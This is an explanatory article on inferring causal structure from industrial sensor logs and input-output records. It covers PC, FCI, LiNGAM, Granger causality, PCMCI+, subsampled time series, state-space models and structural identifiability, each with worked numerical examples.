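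With unlimited data, the algorithm is certain to find the right class if several assumptions hold. The records must be independent of one another, which readings taken a minute apart are not, and the graph must have no loops. The *Markov condition* requires every variable to be independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are held fixed. Kugler and colleagues note that this condition follows from a structural causal model with independent noise terms. The assumptions most likely to cause trouble are faithfulness and the absence of hidden common causes.

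### When effects cancel

Faithfulness is the assumption that variables are independent in the data only where the graph requires it, and never because effects cancel. Here is how it can fail, in an example adapted from Kugler and colleagues. A machine's production rate P raises both its cooling flow F and its temperature T, and the cooling lowers the temperature:

F = P + noise

T = 2P − F + noise

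P and the two noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. When production rises, the machine gets more heat but also more cooling, and with these coefficients the correlation between cooling flow F and temperature T is exactly zero. The PC algorithm therefore removes the line between them and returns a graph in which both affect the production rate P. Both arrows point the wrong way, and the most important one, from cooling flow to temperature, is missing. An operator who trusted this graph would expect turning down the cooling to do no harm, but each unit of cooling removed raises the temperature by one unit.

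No amount of this data would reveal the error, because a model with the wrong graph reproduces the distribution exactly. If the noise were not Gaussian, F and T would be uncorrelated but still dependent, so a test for more general kinds of dependence could detect the missing link.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that an exact cancellation would have probability zero if the coefficients were chosen at random. This argument is weaker for engineered systems, since controllers are often designed to make effects cancel. Even without a controller, a near-cancellation can make a test miss a dependence. If the 2 in the temperature equation were 2.05, the correlation between F and T would be 0.02, and it would take about 10,000 records for this to reach twice its standard error.

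Near-cancellations are common. Kugler and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear Gaussian models, the share of coefficient values that bring some correlation below a given threshold can be surprisingly large, and that it grows quickly with the number of variables and arrows. They also cite a proof that faithfulness alone cannot guarantee any rate at which a method's errors shrink across all faithful models. So the PC algorithm will be right given enough records, but nobody can say how many are enough. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single wrong test can affect the whole graph.

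Sensor noise causes errors that more data doesn't correct. Kun Zhang analyzes a three-variable chain in his lecture *Practical issues*. Suppose that load and winding temperature have a true correlation of 0.8, as do winding and casing temperature, but that the winding sensor adds random errors with half the standard deviation of the true winding temperature. Holding the *measured* winding temperature fixed then leaves a correlation of 0.26 between load and casing temperature, whereas holding the true value fixed would leave none. As the number of records grows, the algorithm becomes more likely to keep a false line between load and casing temperature.

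### Hidden common causes

An analyst who cannot rule out hidden causes can use an extension of the PC algorithm called FCI, for Fast Causal Inference. It removes lines in much the same way but marks each end of a line separately. An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not affect the variable at the other end. A circle means that the algorithm could not determine whether it does. For the joined pipes, FCI puts arrowheads at C and circles at A and B. This means that the flow in C affects neither of the others, but A might affect C, share a hidden cause with it, or both. For the two correlated measurements X and Y, FCI returns a line with a circle at each end, which allows all three of the original models.

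Sometimes FCI can show that a hidden cause exists. Suppose two machines stand on the same floor, and the log contains each machine's speed and vibration. The two vibrations are correlated, but each machine's speed is independent of the other machine's vibration. If the first vibration caused the second, the first machine's speed would be related to the second vibration too. The same reasoning rules out an effect in the other direction. Something unrecorded, such as the floor, must be shaking both machines, so FCI draws a line between the two vibrations with an arrowhead at each end. FCI can also sometimes rule out a hidden cause. In the tank example, the flow in A is independent of the level in D at a given flow in C, which could not be true if C and D had a hidden common cause.

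If faithfulness holds, the data can therefore contradict the assumption that there are no hidden causes, but only if the log happens to contain the right variables. If it recorded only the two vibrations and not the speeds, FCI would find no evidence of a hidden cause. Glymour and colleagues point out that even in a case like the two machines, no method that relies only on conditional independence can tell whether a machine's speed affects its vibration or shares a hidden cause with it.

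### Using the shape of the noise

Independence tests alone cannot determine the direction of an arrow between two variables. To do that, an analyst has to assume something about the form of the equations. For example, LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) assumes that the effects are linear, that the noise is non-Gaussian, and that there are no hidden common causes.

Take the model in which X causes Y, with Y = 0.8X + 0.6N, but let X and N each be spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which again gives a variance of 1. An analyst who predicts Y from X by linear regression is left with the error 0.6N. This error is independent of X, because N is. Now the analyst predicts X from Y. The best linear prediction is 0.8Y, and the error is

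X − 0.8Y = 0.36X − 0.48N

The error from regressing X on Y is uncorrelated with Y, as regression errors always are, but not independent of it. When Y is 0, the error can be anything from −1.30 to 1.30. When Y is at its maximum of 2.42, X and N must also be at their maximums, so the error can only be −0.21. The errors are independent of the predictor only if the regression predicts the effect from the cause, so X must be the cause.

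With Gaussian noise the asymmetry disappears, because uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are always independent. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, this is the only exception. Y and the backward error are both weighted sums of X and N, and two such sums can be independent only if X and N are both Gaussian. For more than two variables, a version called DirectLiNGAM looks for a variable that is independent of the errors left after using it to predict each of the others. It puts this variable first in the causal order, then repeats the search among the rest.

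The analyst can check some of these assumptions in the same data. If the errors look Gaussian, the method cannot be expected to work. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly Gaussian noise should be rare, since a sum of independent influences is exactly Gaussian only if each of them is. But sums of many small influences are close to Gaussian, and Kugler and colleagues found in simulations that DirectLiNGAM fails as the noise approaches that shape. They know of no theory that gives the amount of data needed. If the true model is linear with non-Gaussian noise and includes a hidden common cause, neither direction leaves an independent error, so the analyst can tell that something is wrong. Zhang shows that sensor noise has a similar effect.

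### Curved relationships and equal variances

Additive-noise models replace the straight line with a curve, so that Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of X and may now be Gaussian. For example, the heat produced in a resistor is proportional to the square of the current. Suppose the current varies symmetrically around zero and the heat reading has some independent noise. Predicting heat from current leaves errors of the same size at every current. But a given amount of heat could come from a current in either direction, so the best prediction of current from heat is always zero, and the errors grow with the heat.

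A broader version, the post-nonlinear model, also allows a sensor to distort the result. Glymour and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, it determines the causal direction in all but five special cases, including the linear Gaussian one. As with LiNGAM, the assumed form is wrong if the errors are dependent in both directions. If they are independent in both, the data fit the assumed form but don't determine the direction.

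For linear Gaussian models, one can instead assume that all the noise terms have the same variance. The effect then has a larger variance than its cause, because it inherits some of the cause's variation and adds noise of its own. The correlation fixes the exact ratio of the two variances, so the assumption can easily fail. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the effect must be 2.78 times that of the cause. In the three models at the start, X and Y have equal variances, so the assumption is false for them. A ratio of 2.78 would not show that the assumption is true, however, and the assumption makes little sense for most sensor logs because variance depends on the choice of units. Recording power in watts instead of kilowatts makes its variance a million times larger, which may reverse the apparent direction of cause and effect.

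### What a passed check is worth

A successful check supports the direction only among models of the assumed form. Zhang shows why with a construction that works for any two continuous variables. In the LiNGAM data, X causes Y. For each record, let R be the fraction of records with the same Y that have a smaller X. R is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of Y, so it is independent of Y. X can be calculated exactly from Y and R, and the equation for X is a structural equation in which Y causes X and R is the noise. This equation fits the data perfectly but wrongly implies that setting X would not affect Y.

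The only reason to prefer the LiNGAM model is that its equation is a straight line with added noise, while its rival's is complicated. Physics may justify that preference for a resistor or a pipe, but it is harder to defend when nothing is known about the mechanism. Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly chosen among such assumptions by convention and mathematical beauty. They note that one could just as well assume that the true graph is the only member of its equivalence class, or that variances increase from causes to effects. Each assumption would also determine the whole graph from the joint distribution, and the resulting graphs need not agree.

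## Does the time order of measurements settle what causes what?

The joint distribution of unordered records does not determine the direction of many arrows, but a sensor log also contains times. An effect can't come before its cause, which rules out every graph with an arrow from a later reading to an earlier one. For example, if two measurements X and Y have Gaussian noise, and X at one minute has a correlation of 0.8 with Y at the next, the reading of Y did not cause the reading of X. Either X affects Y, or the two readings have a common cause (which may be an even earlier reading of Y), or both.

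Time order also helps when causes form a loop. The PC algorithm requires a graph without loops, but in the refrigeration plant that Mogensen and colleagues studied, the coolant flows in a circle. Treating each variable at each moment as a separate variable removes the loop. A compressor at 10:00 then affects a turbine at 10:01, which affects the compressor at 10:02, and no arrow leads back to the compressor at 10:00.

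### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger formalised a test that takes earlier readings into account. X *Granger-causes* Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y for a forecaster who already knows the past of all the other recorded variables, including Y. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, describes the standard version, which compares two regressions. With two variables and one lag, they are:

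Y(t) = a × Y(t−1) + error

Y(t) = a × Y(t−1) + b × X(t−1) + error

An F-test then shows whether adding X shrinks the errors by more than chance would explain. If adding X lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.8 in a log of 500 records, the F statistic is the reduction divided by the remaining variance, multiplied by roughly the number of records, which gives about 124. If X's past were useless for predicting Y, F would exceed 3.9 only 5% of the time. *Transfer entropy* extends the idea to relationships of any shape by measuring how much information X's past gives about Y's next value beyond what Y's own past gives.

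Elvira warns that the name "Granger causality" can mislead. The test detects whether X helps predict Y, which doesn't imply that intervening on X would change Y.

### The PCMCI+ algorithm, step by step

With 40 sensors and 10 lags, each regression has 400 coefficients, and real effects become hard to detect. Granger's test also misses effects that arrive before the next reading. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, tackles both problems with PCMCI+, which adapts the PC algorithm to time series. The user chooses a maximum lag, a significance level and a test for conditional independence. The algorithm then works as follows:

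1. For each variable, list every variable at every earlier lag as a possible cause. Remove the candidates that are independent of it, then those that are independent of it once the strongest other candidate is held fixed, then the two strongest, and so on. Stop only after a round that removes nothing.
2. Keep the lagged links that survive, and draw a line without arrowheads between every pair of readings with the same timestamp.
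3. Test every link again, holding fixed the surviving candidates for *both* of its ends, together with various sets of same-time neighbours. Remove the link if any test finds independence.
4. Point the lagged links forward in time, and use the PC algorithm's rules to orient as many same-time links as possible.

In October 2026, Runge corrected the stopping rule in step 1 because the original version could stop too early. In the main simulation, the correction changed about 3% of the final graphs and hardly affected their accuracy.

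Step 3 is designed for variables that change slowly, such as temperatures, where each reading mostly repeats the last. If a test holds fixed only the cause's previous reading, the cause has little variation left, while the effect keeps all of its variation. The ordinary PC algorithm therefore tends to drop true links between such variables and then add false ones. In Runge's simulations with five slow variables and 500 time steps, PCMCI+ found 66% of the true lagged links between different variables and 87% of the true same-time links. It reported a link in fewer than 1% of the cases where none existed.

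Slow change can also help with step 4. Suppose a motor's winding heats its casing within a minute, so the effect appears in readings with the same timestamp. The winding stays warm for a while, so its previous reading is related to the casing's present temperature. This relation disappears when the algorithm holds the winding's present temperature and the casing's previous one fixed. The winding's present temperature is therefore not a collider, and the arrow must run from winding to casing. The algorithm could not have found this direction from unordered records of the two temperatures.

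Runge proves that, with unlimited data, PCMCI+ finds every link and as many directions as the Markov equivalence class allows. The proof requires no hidden common causes, a form of faithfulness, and sensors that measure without error. The same equations must also apply throughout the log, the maximum lag must cover the slowest direct effect, and the timestamps must be in the right order. Sensor logs can violate all of these conditions.

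### Hidden causes with different delays

Suppose pressure surges in an unmeasured supply line reach sensor X after one minute and sensor Z after two:

X(t) = surge(t−1) + noise

Z(t) = surge(t−2) + noise

The surges and both noise terms are independent from minute to minute, and each has a variance of 1. X at one minute contains the same surge as Z at the next, so using past values of X to predict Z lowers the error variance from 2 to 1.5. Past values of Z don't improve predictions of X. A Granger test will therefore find a one-way effect from X to Z, and the evidence will look stronger with a longer log, even though setting X would not change Z.

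Time-series versions of FCI, such as tsFCI and LPCMCI, allow for hidden common causes. In this example, they would put an arrowhead at Z, because Z comes later, and a circle at X, which leaves open whether X affects Z.

These methods can sometimes do better if each reading of X depends partly on the one before. If X affected Z, older readings of X would also be related to Z. Here they are not, because they contain only older surges, so the algorithm can conclude that a hidden cause links X and Z. This doesn't work if the surges persist, as weather does, because older readings of X are then related to Z too. Elvira adds that even when these methods flag a hidden cause, they do not recover the hidden process.

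Ferdous, Hossain and Gani (2025), in *TimeGraph*, tested both approaches on simulated data with four recorded variables and 500 records. With linear effects, Gaussian noise and no hidden variables, PCMCI+ found every true link and no false ones. When they added a hidden common cause, PCMCI+ found 67% of the true links, and half of the links it reported were false. LPCMCI found all the true links in the same data, and a quarter of the links it reported were false. Without a hidden cause, however, LPCMCI did worse than PCMCI+. When the effects involved squares and cubes, again with Gaussian noise and no hidden variables, neither method found any true links. There was only one dataset of each kind, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

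Time can also help to measure an effect despite a hidden cause. Suppose X affects Y one minute later, and an unrecorded disturbance affects both. X depends on its own past values, but the disturbance does not depend on its own. The reading of X two minutes before Y is then related to Y only through the reading of X one minute before Y. Dividing the earlier reading's covariance with Y by its covariance with the later reading gives the size of the effect. Hochsprung, Runge and Gerhardus (2025), in *Using Time Structure to Estimate Causal Effects*, prove that similar calculations work for many linear systems, including some in which the hidden cause also depends on its own past. Wright's method had too few equations for the pump with an unrecorded influence, but in a time series each extra lag can supply another equation. The analyst doesn't need to measure any other variable, but does need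 to know which variables affect which, and after what delays.

The error is less serious if the hidden variable is an intermediate step in a causal chain. Elvira simulated a chain of five variables and left the middle one out of the log. Granger's test then gave three false direct links. For the link across the missing variable, the F statistic rose from 19 with 2,000 records to 800 with 50,000. That link reflects a real effect, but one that passes through the missing variable. In a single run, another method recovered the whole chain when Elvira specified that there were five variables and what each sensor measured, but not when the number was set to four.

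### Logging slower than the process

Many logs skip steps of the process they record. Let X, Y and Z be the temperatures of a boiler, a pipe and a radiator, each expressed as a distance from its average. The boiler heats the pipe, and the pipe heats the radiator:

X(t+1) = 0.5 × X(t) + noise

Y(t+1) = 0.5 × X(t) + 0.5 × Y(t) + noise

Z(t+1) = 0.5 × Y(t) + 0.5 × Z(t) + noise

The coefficients form a lag matrix with one row per equation. If the logger saves readings only every second minute, the analyst sees the result of applying these equations twice, which squares the matrix.

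| Equation for | Coefficients of X, Y, Z, logging every minute | Coefficients of X, Y, Z, logging every second minute |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Y | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 |
| Z | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |

The boiler now appears to have a direct effect of 0.25 on the radiator. This effect comes from heat that passed through the pipe between readings (0.5 × 0.5). A longer log does not remove this false arrow. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, point out that such errors have practical consequences. Here, an engineer might conclude that controlling the radiator requires controlling both the boiler and the pipe, when controlling the pipe is enough.

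Skipping steps can also hide a real effect. Suppose X affects Y, which is a setting that somebody readjusts every minute and tends to overcorrect:

X(t+1) = 0.5 × X(t) + noise

Y(t+1) = 0.4 × X(t) − 0.5 × Y(t) + noise

The matrix has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.4, −0.5). Its square, which gives the effects over two minutes, has the rows (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25), so the 0.4 effect of X on Y disappears. It disappears because X affects Y in two ways that cancel. X can persist through the first minute and raise Y in the second, which contributes 0.5 × 0.4, or it can raise Y in the first minute, and that rise then lowers Y in the second, which contributes 0.4 × (−0.5). If each noise term has a variance of 1, the only remaining link is a correlation of 0.15 between the unpredictable parts of X and Y, which arises because X in the unlogged minute affected both. Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2017) give a similar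 example in *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*.

An exact cancellation requires a coincidence, unlike the false arrow from boiler to radiator. But the example also shows that slow logging can make the direction of an effect unidentifiable. Here is a model in which Y affects X instead:

X(t+1) = 0.5 × X(t) − 0.355 × Y(t) + noise

Y(t+1) = −0.5 × Y(t) + noise

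If the noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with variances of 0.887 for X and 1.128 for Y, this model predicts the same two-minute log as the original with Gaussian noise, apart from rounding. No one could tell the two models apart, even from an unlimited record with perfect clocks, although setting X changes Y only in the original.

### What can still be recovered from a slow log

If the noise is not Gaussian, the missing effect may be recoverable. The unpredictable part of each two-minute change is the latest minute's noise plus the unlogged minute's noise multiplied once by the lag matrix, so it still contains the lost 0.4. Non-Gaussian noise makes it possible to separate this mixture into its independent parts. Tank and colleagues prove that the whole lag matrix is identifiable for linear models with one lag. Their proof assumes that the analyst knows how many steps the logger skips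 and that the noise terms have different, asymmetric distributions. They extend the approach to sensors that log at different rates.

Hyttinen and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the noise or the effects. They start from the graph that fits the slow log, and a constraint solver lists all the faster graphs that could have produced it. There are usually several, even if the analyst knows how many steps were skipped. When every second step was missing, the solver could find up to 1,000 such graphs within an hour for a sparse system of 65 variables. *Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning from Undersampled Graphs* (Abavisani, 2022) describes a method that handles more than 100 variables without knowing how many steps are missing.

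*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) goes further. It uses later readings of a variable as stand-ins for its unlogged values, and reports that this identifies the whole causal structure without assuming any particular form for the equations. But any such guarantee needs assumptions that exclude pairs like the two models above, because they produce the same log.

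Irregular gaps can cause fewer problems than regular ones. *ITSY* (2026) presents a discovery method for irregular series and treats logging at fixed intervals as a special case that earlier researchers had found difficult. If readings drop out at random and fewer than half are missing, the log still contains many consecutive pairs. In the example of the readjusted setting, an analyst could estimate the 0.4 from those pairs alone.

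Many physical processes change continuously, with no smallest time step. Elvira shows that a continuous chain produces a false direct link at any logging interval, but that this link shrinks faster than the true ones as the interval gets shorter. If the two true links each have a strength of about 0.1 over one interval, the false link has a strength of about 0.005. With an interval a tenth as long, the true links are about 0.01 and the false one about 0.00005.

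Continuous-time methods avoid the false link by modelling how fast each variable changes at every instant. Some of them test *local independence*, which means that the past of X does not improve predictions of how Y is about to change. These methods also suit readings taken at irregular times, but the readings must still be frequent enough, since a variable that completes one full cycle between readings looks the same as one that completes two.

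Logging as fast as possible doesn't fully solve the problem either, because successive readings become nearly identical and individual tests less reliable. Mogensen and colleagues' plant records most variables about 14 times a second, much faster than it changes in relevant ways. They suggest that a lower rate may work better for modelling, but warn that discarding readings can complicate causal discovery. Different parts of the plant may also change at different speeds, so a single rate may not suit them all.

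### Averages, compressed histories and clocks

Some databases store averages instead of single readings. If X affects Y one minute later and the log contains hourly averages, 59 of every 60 effects fall in the same hour as their causes. Almost all of the lagged relationship then becomes a same-time correlation, which gives much less evidence of which variable affects the other.

Filling gaps in the data can even reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a database holds a temperature of 50 °C at 10:00 and 60 °C at 10:10, with nothing in between, but a valve opened at 10:07 and the temperature jumped a minute later. If an analyst fills in each minute by drawing a straight line between the stored points, the temperature at 10:06 is 56 °C, so it appears to rise before the valve opens. Repeating the last stored value avoids this but delays the rise until 10:10. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues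 (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, advise analysts to discuss this choice with plant staff for each sensor. They add that many plants have stopped compressing their records as storage has become cheaper, but that older records may still be compressed.

Timestamps can be wrong too. Siang and colleagues describe plants where equipment from several vendors runs on separate clocks. If a thermometer's clock is two minutes slow, a response that came one minute after a valve opened will appear one minute before it. A method that relies on time order will then wrongly rule out the valve as the cause. Laboratory results may arrive hours or days after someone took the sample, so the analyst needs the sampling time. Operators often record it by flipping a switch, sometimes too early or too late. Material also spends less time in the equipment when the plant runs faster, so a single fixed lag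 between cause and effect may not describe the whole log.

Random sensor errors hide true links and create false ones. Elvira simulated a five-variable chain with 500 records, and Granger's test found all the true links when the sensors were perfect but only 38% at the highest noise level. In another simulation, the true model had 9 lagged coefficients, but an ordinary regression on the noisy readings produced 50, even with 200,000 records.

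Physical knowledge can make up for some of these problems. Elvira also compared methods on simulated recordings from electrodes in the heart, where signals spread only between neighbours. The score is 1 for a perfect graph and 0 if no true link is found. In each of nine settings, the best method was one that allowed links only between nearby electrodes, with scores from 0.63 to 1. Two versions of PCMCI, the predecessor of PCMCI+, worked without this restriction and scored between 0.05 and 0.24.

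## Can a system's internal structure be worked out from its inputs and outputs?

Besides sensor readings, control engineers usually record a system's inputs, such as the position of a valve or the power of a heater, and they often vary these inputs on purpose. Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts (2017), in *Identification in Dynamic Networks*, note that models of industrial plants typically come from dedicated tests of this kind. If nothing in the system influences the inputs, records of the inputs and outputs can show what each input does to each output. But they may not show how the system produces that response, so they may not show what would happen if someone changed one of its parts.

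### Two tanks with the same record

Suppose water flows into tank 1 at a rate that an engineer chooses and records. Pipes carry water from tank 1 to tank 2 and back, and either tank may leak. A sensor measures the water in tank 1, but tank 2 has no sensor. Let u be the inflow in litres per minute, and let x₁ and x₂ be the litres of water in the tanks. Every flow out of a tank is proportional to the amount of water in it:

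x₁′ = u − (k₀₁ + k₂₁) × x₁ + k₁₂ × x₂

x₂′ = k₂₁ × x₁ − (k₀₂ + k₁₂) × x₂

The prime stands for the rate of change per minute. Here are two sets of rate constants:

| Flow | Rate constant | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from tank 1 | k₀₁ | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Tank 1 to tank 2 | k₂₁ | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Tank 2 to tank 1 | k₁₂ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Leak from tank 2 | k₀₂ | 0.20 | 0 |

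If both tanks start empty, the two versions give exactly the same readings for tank 1, whatever the inflow. To see why, solve the first equation for x₂ and substitute the result into the second. This leaves an equation that contains only recorded quantities:

x₁″ + (a + b) × x₁′ + (ab − c) × x₁ = u′ + b × u

Here a = k₀₁ + k₂₁, b = k₀₂ + k₁₂ and c = k₂₁ × k₁₂. The four rate constants affect the record only through these three combinations, which equal 0.4, 0.4 and 0.06 in both versions.

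With a steady inflow of 10 litres per minute, tank 1 settles at 40 litres in both versions. But if someone repairs its leak, tank 1 settles at about 67 litres in the first version. In the second, tank 2 doesn't leak either, so the water has no way out and the tanks eventually overflow. The engineer could not have predicted which of these would happen from any record made before the repair.

### Changing the hidden variables

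In the second version, tank 2 always holds half as much water as in the first, but returns it twice as fast. The two versions therefore differ only in the scale of a variable that nobody measures. The same freedom exists in every *state-space model*, which describes a system by a list of internal variables x, called the state:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

The matrix A contains the effects of the state variables on one another, B contains the effects of the inputs u, and C relates the state to the measured outputs y. Now take any invertible matrix T and define new state variables z = Tx. Substitution gives

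z′ = (TAT⁻¹)z + (TB)u

y = (CT⁻¹)z

This model gives the same output as the original for every input. But TAT⁻¹ can have zeros in different places from A, so the new model can have a different causal graph. For the first version of the tanks, z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.41x₂ and z₂ = 0.5x₁ − 0.41x₂ give a model of two tanks with no pipe between them. Each tank gets half the inflow, the tanks drain with rate constants 0.155 and 0.645, and the sensor measures their total contents.

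Engineers often summarise a linear system's input-output behaviour with a *transfer function*, G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B, which gives the response to inputs of every frequency. A change of state coordinates T cancels out of this formula, so even a perfectly known transfer function doesn't determine A. Engineers can use it to predict the effect of changing the inputs, but not the effect of repairing a leak or blocking a pipe.

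Knowing how the parts connect restricts which changes of variables are possible. In the tank example, it rules out the two separate tanks but still allows the engineer to halve the contents of tank 2. *On Structural Identification* (Travis and Haddock, 1981) bases a general test on this idea. If the inputs can steer every state variable and the outputs contain information about all of them, the parameters are identifiable if and only if no change of variables turns the model into another of the permitted form.

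### A ring that the transfer function hides

*Dynamical Structure Functions for the Estimation of LTI Networks with Limited Information*, by Gonçalves and Warnick, gives an example with four variables in a ring, where each variable affects the next and the fourth affects the first. Sensors measure the first three variables, each of which has its own input. The transfer function is a three-by-three table with no zero entries, because anything that enters the ring eventually reaches every variable. A network in which every variable directly affects every other would generally also have no zero entries.

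The *dynamical structure function* that Gonçalves and Warnick propose contains more information than the transfer function but less than the full state-space model. It describes the measured variables Y and the inputs U by

Y = QY + PU

Q contains the effects of the measured variables on one another, and P contains the effects of the inputs on the measured variables. Both leave out effects that pass through another measured variable, but they may include effects that pass through hidden ones. For the ring, Q has three nonzero entries, for the effects of the first variable on the second, the second on the third, and the third on the first. The last of these effects passes through the hidden fourth variable.

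The transfer function alone doesn't determine Q and P. With three measured variables and three inputs, Q has six unknown entries and P has nine, but the transfer function gives only nine equations. One solution always sets Q to zero, which means no measured variable affects another. An engineer can add six equations by establishing that each input directly affects only its own variable, and can then recover the three links of the ring by inverting the transfer function. Gonçalves and Warnick prove that this knowledge about the inputs is necessary and sufficient when there are as many inputs as measured variables and nothing is known about Q. Knowing that some measured variables don't affect each other can replace part of it.

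The problem gets harder with fewer inputs. In another of their examples, a single input drives one measured variable, which drives a second. The same transfer function fits a system in which the input drives the second variable through a hidden one, and the first variable has no effect on the second. If someone held the first variable fixed, the second would stop responding to the input in the original system but would still respond in the system with the hidden variable.

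Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers (2016) show in *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* that whether a given set of tests is sufficient can depend on the true wiring. Suppose one test signal enters at machines 1 and 3, another enters at machine 2, and there is no noise. If machine 1 drives machine 2, which drives machine 3, every link can be worked out from the records. But if machine 1 drives machine 3, which drives machine 2, then machines 1 and 3 respond only to the first test signal. Each one's output can be calculated from the other's, so it is impossible to tell from the records which of them drives machine 2.

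It is easier to estimate one link in a network whose wiring is already known. Van den Hof and colleagues show that the engineer needs to measure enough signals to block every other path from the link's input to its output, and every loop around the output. An unmeasured disturbance that affects both the output and one of these signals is a confounder and distorts the estimate. The engineer can avoid this distortion by using only the part of each signal that comes from the test inputs, because the disturbance doesn't affect the test inputs.

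### Structural identifiability

*On Structural Identifiability* (Bellman and Åström, 1970) introduced the concept of structural identifiability to work out how much input-output measurements reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings uniquely. A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if noise-free records, as long as necessary, leave only one possible value for it. If they leave more than one value, but finitely many, it is only locally identifiable.

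If both tanks leak, none of the four rate constants is structurally identifiable. Meshkat and Sullivant (2013) show in *Identifiable reparametrizations of linear compartment models* that the same problem affects any number of connected tanks if every tank can leak and only tank 1 has an input and a sensor.

If the engineer knows that tank 2 has no leak, then k₁₂ must be 0.4, because b is 0.4. Dividing 0.06 by 0.4 gives k₂₁ = 0.15, which leaves 0.25 for k₀₁, so all four constants are identifiable. Meshkat, Sullivant and Eisenberg (2014), in *Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models*, similarly prove that the models in a large class become at least locally identifiable when only one compartment leaks. But the engineer has to know which tank leaks, because a model with a leak constant of 0.25 in tank 1 alone and a model with the same leak constant in tank 2 alone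 both fit the record perfectly.

The position of the sensor matters too. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) analyzes the two-tank model with no leak in tank 2, as a model of how a drug moves between blood and tissue. If the sensor is in tank 2, swapping k₀₁ and k₁₂ doesn't change the record, so the engineer can't tell whether the leak constant is 0.25 and the return constant 0.40, or the other way round. If there is no input and the starting amounts are unknown, a sensor in either tank leaves infinitely many possible values for all three constants.

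Rough outside knowledge is sometimes enough to choose between two solutions. In a standard model of HIV infection, the rate at which the body clears virus particles and the rate at which infected cells die can't be told apart from measurements of the amount of virus alone. Fitting the equations with a neural network wouldn't remove this ambiguity. But Alsammani cites earlier estimates that virus particles last about 0.3 days and infected cells 2.2 days, so the faster rate must be the one at which particles are cleared.

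### Inputs that vary enough

Even a structurally identifiable model needs informative inputs. Suppose the inflow stays at 10 litres per minute and tank 1 stays at 40 litres for a year. Nothing changes, so every term with a prime is zero. If the engineer knows that tank 2 doesn't leak, the record gives k₀₁ = 10/40 = 0.25, because tank 1's leak must carry away everything that flows in. But the engineer can't tell from the record how fast the tanks exchange water. Another year at the same setting wouldn't help, but a single sudden change in the inflow could, because how tank 1 moves to its new level depends on the exchange.

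*Persistent excitation* means enough variation in the input. An input is persistently exciting of order L if no single linear equation holds for every run of L consecutive values. A constant input fails for L = 2, because each value equals the one before. A single sine wave fails for L = 3, because two values determine the next. A long enough record of independent random values from a continuous range almost certainly passes for any chosen L. Models with more unknowns generally need an input of higher order.

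Plant operators usually try to keep the plant steady, so its ordinary logs may contain little excitation. Steady readings can also be misleading. Gonçalves and Warnick describe two measured variables that raise each other directly but also lower each other through a hidden variable. At steady state the two effects cancel, so the measured variables appear unconnected, and their influence on each other is visible only while the system is changing.

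Baumann, Solowjow and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Causal Structure in Dynamical Systems* that the influence of a stable system's starting state gradually fades. They therefore generally prefer several short experiments to one long one when comparing how a system behaves from different starting states.

### When the answer exists but the data are too poor

*Practical identifiability* concerns whether a limited, noisy record determines the parameters precisely enough to be useful. It has no generally accepted mathematical definition, according to *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025). A parameter that can't be determined from perfect data can't be determined from limited, noisy data either, so engineers check structural identifiability first.

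Suppose again that tank 2 has no leak and k₀₁ is 0.25, but the tanks exchange water much faster, with k₂₁ = 1.5 and k₁₂ = 4. The engineer pours 100 litres into tank 1 and takes a reading every minute. Most of the exchange is over before the first reading, so doubling both exchange constants would change the readings by at most about 0.6 litres. All the constants are structurally identifiable, but with a sensor error of 1 litre, the engineer could hardly tell the original exchange from one twice as fast. Readings every few seconds would help much more than a longer record.

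### Recovering equations from one trajectory

Some methods try to find the differential equations themselves, without the engineer specifying which variables affect which. A well-known example, SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics), first calculates how fast each variable is changing at each moment. It then fits each rate with a weighted sum of candidate terms, such as x₁, x₂ and x₁ × x₂. It removes the terms with small coefficients and refits the rest, repeating these two steps until the equation stops changing.

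Suppose two identical adjoining rooms cool down with their heaters off. Let r₁ and r₂ be their temperatures above the outdoor temperature, with time in hours:

r₁′ = −0.3 × r₁ + 0.1 × r₂

r₂′ = 0.1 × r₁ − 0.3 × r₂

If both rooms start 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature, they stay equally warm and cool at the same rate. The simpler equations r₁′ = −0.2 × r₁ and r₂′ = −0.2 × r₂ then fit perfectly, although they imply that no heat passes between the rooms. If someone holds the first room at 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature, the second settles at 3.3 degrees above outdoors under the true equations, but cools to the outdoor temperature under the simpler ones. A method that selects equations with fewer terms would select the wrong ones. It could equally well select r₁′ = −0.2 × r₂, in which the first room cools only because the second is warm.

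If the rooms start at 10 and 4 degrees instead, the true equations are the only linear ones that fit a perfect record of both temperatures. According to a theorem restated in *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), this works for a linear system unless the trajectory stays within an *invariant subspace*. An invariant subspace is a smaller set of states that the system never leaves once it is there, such as the line where both rooms are equally warm.

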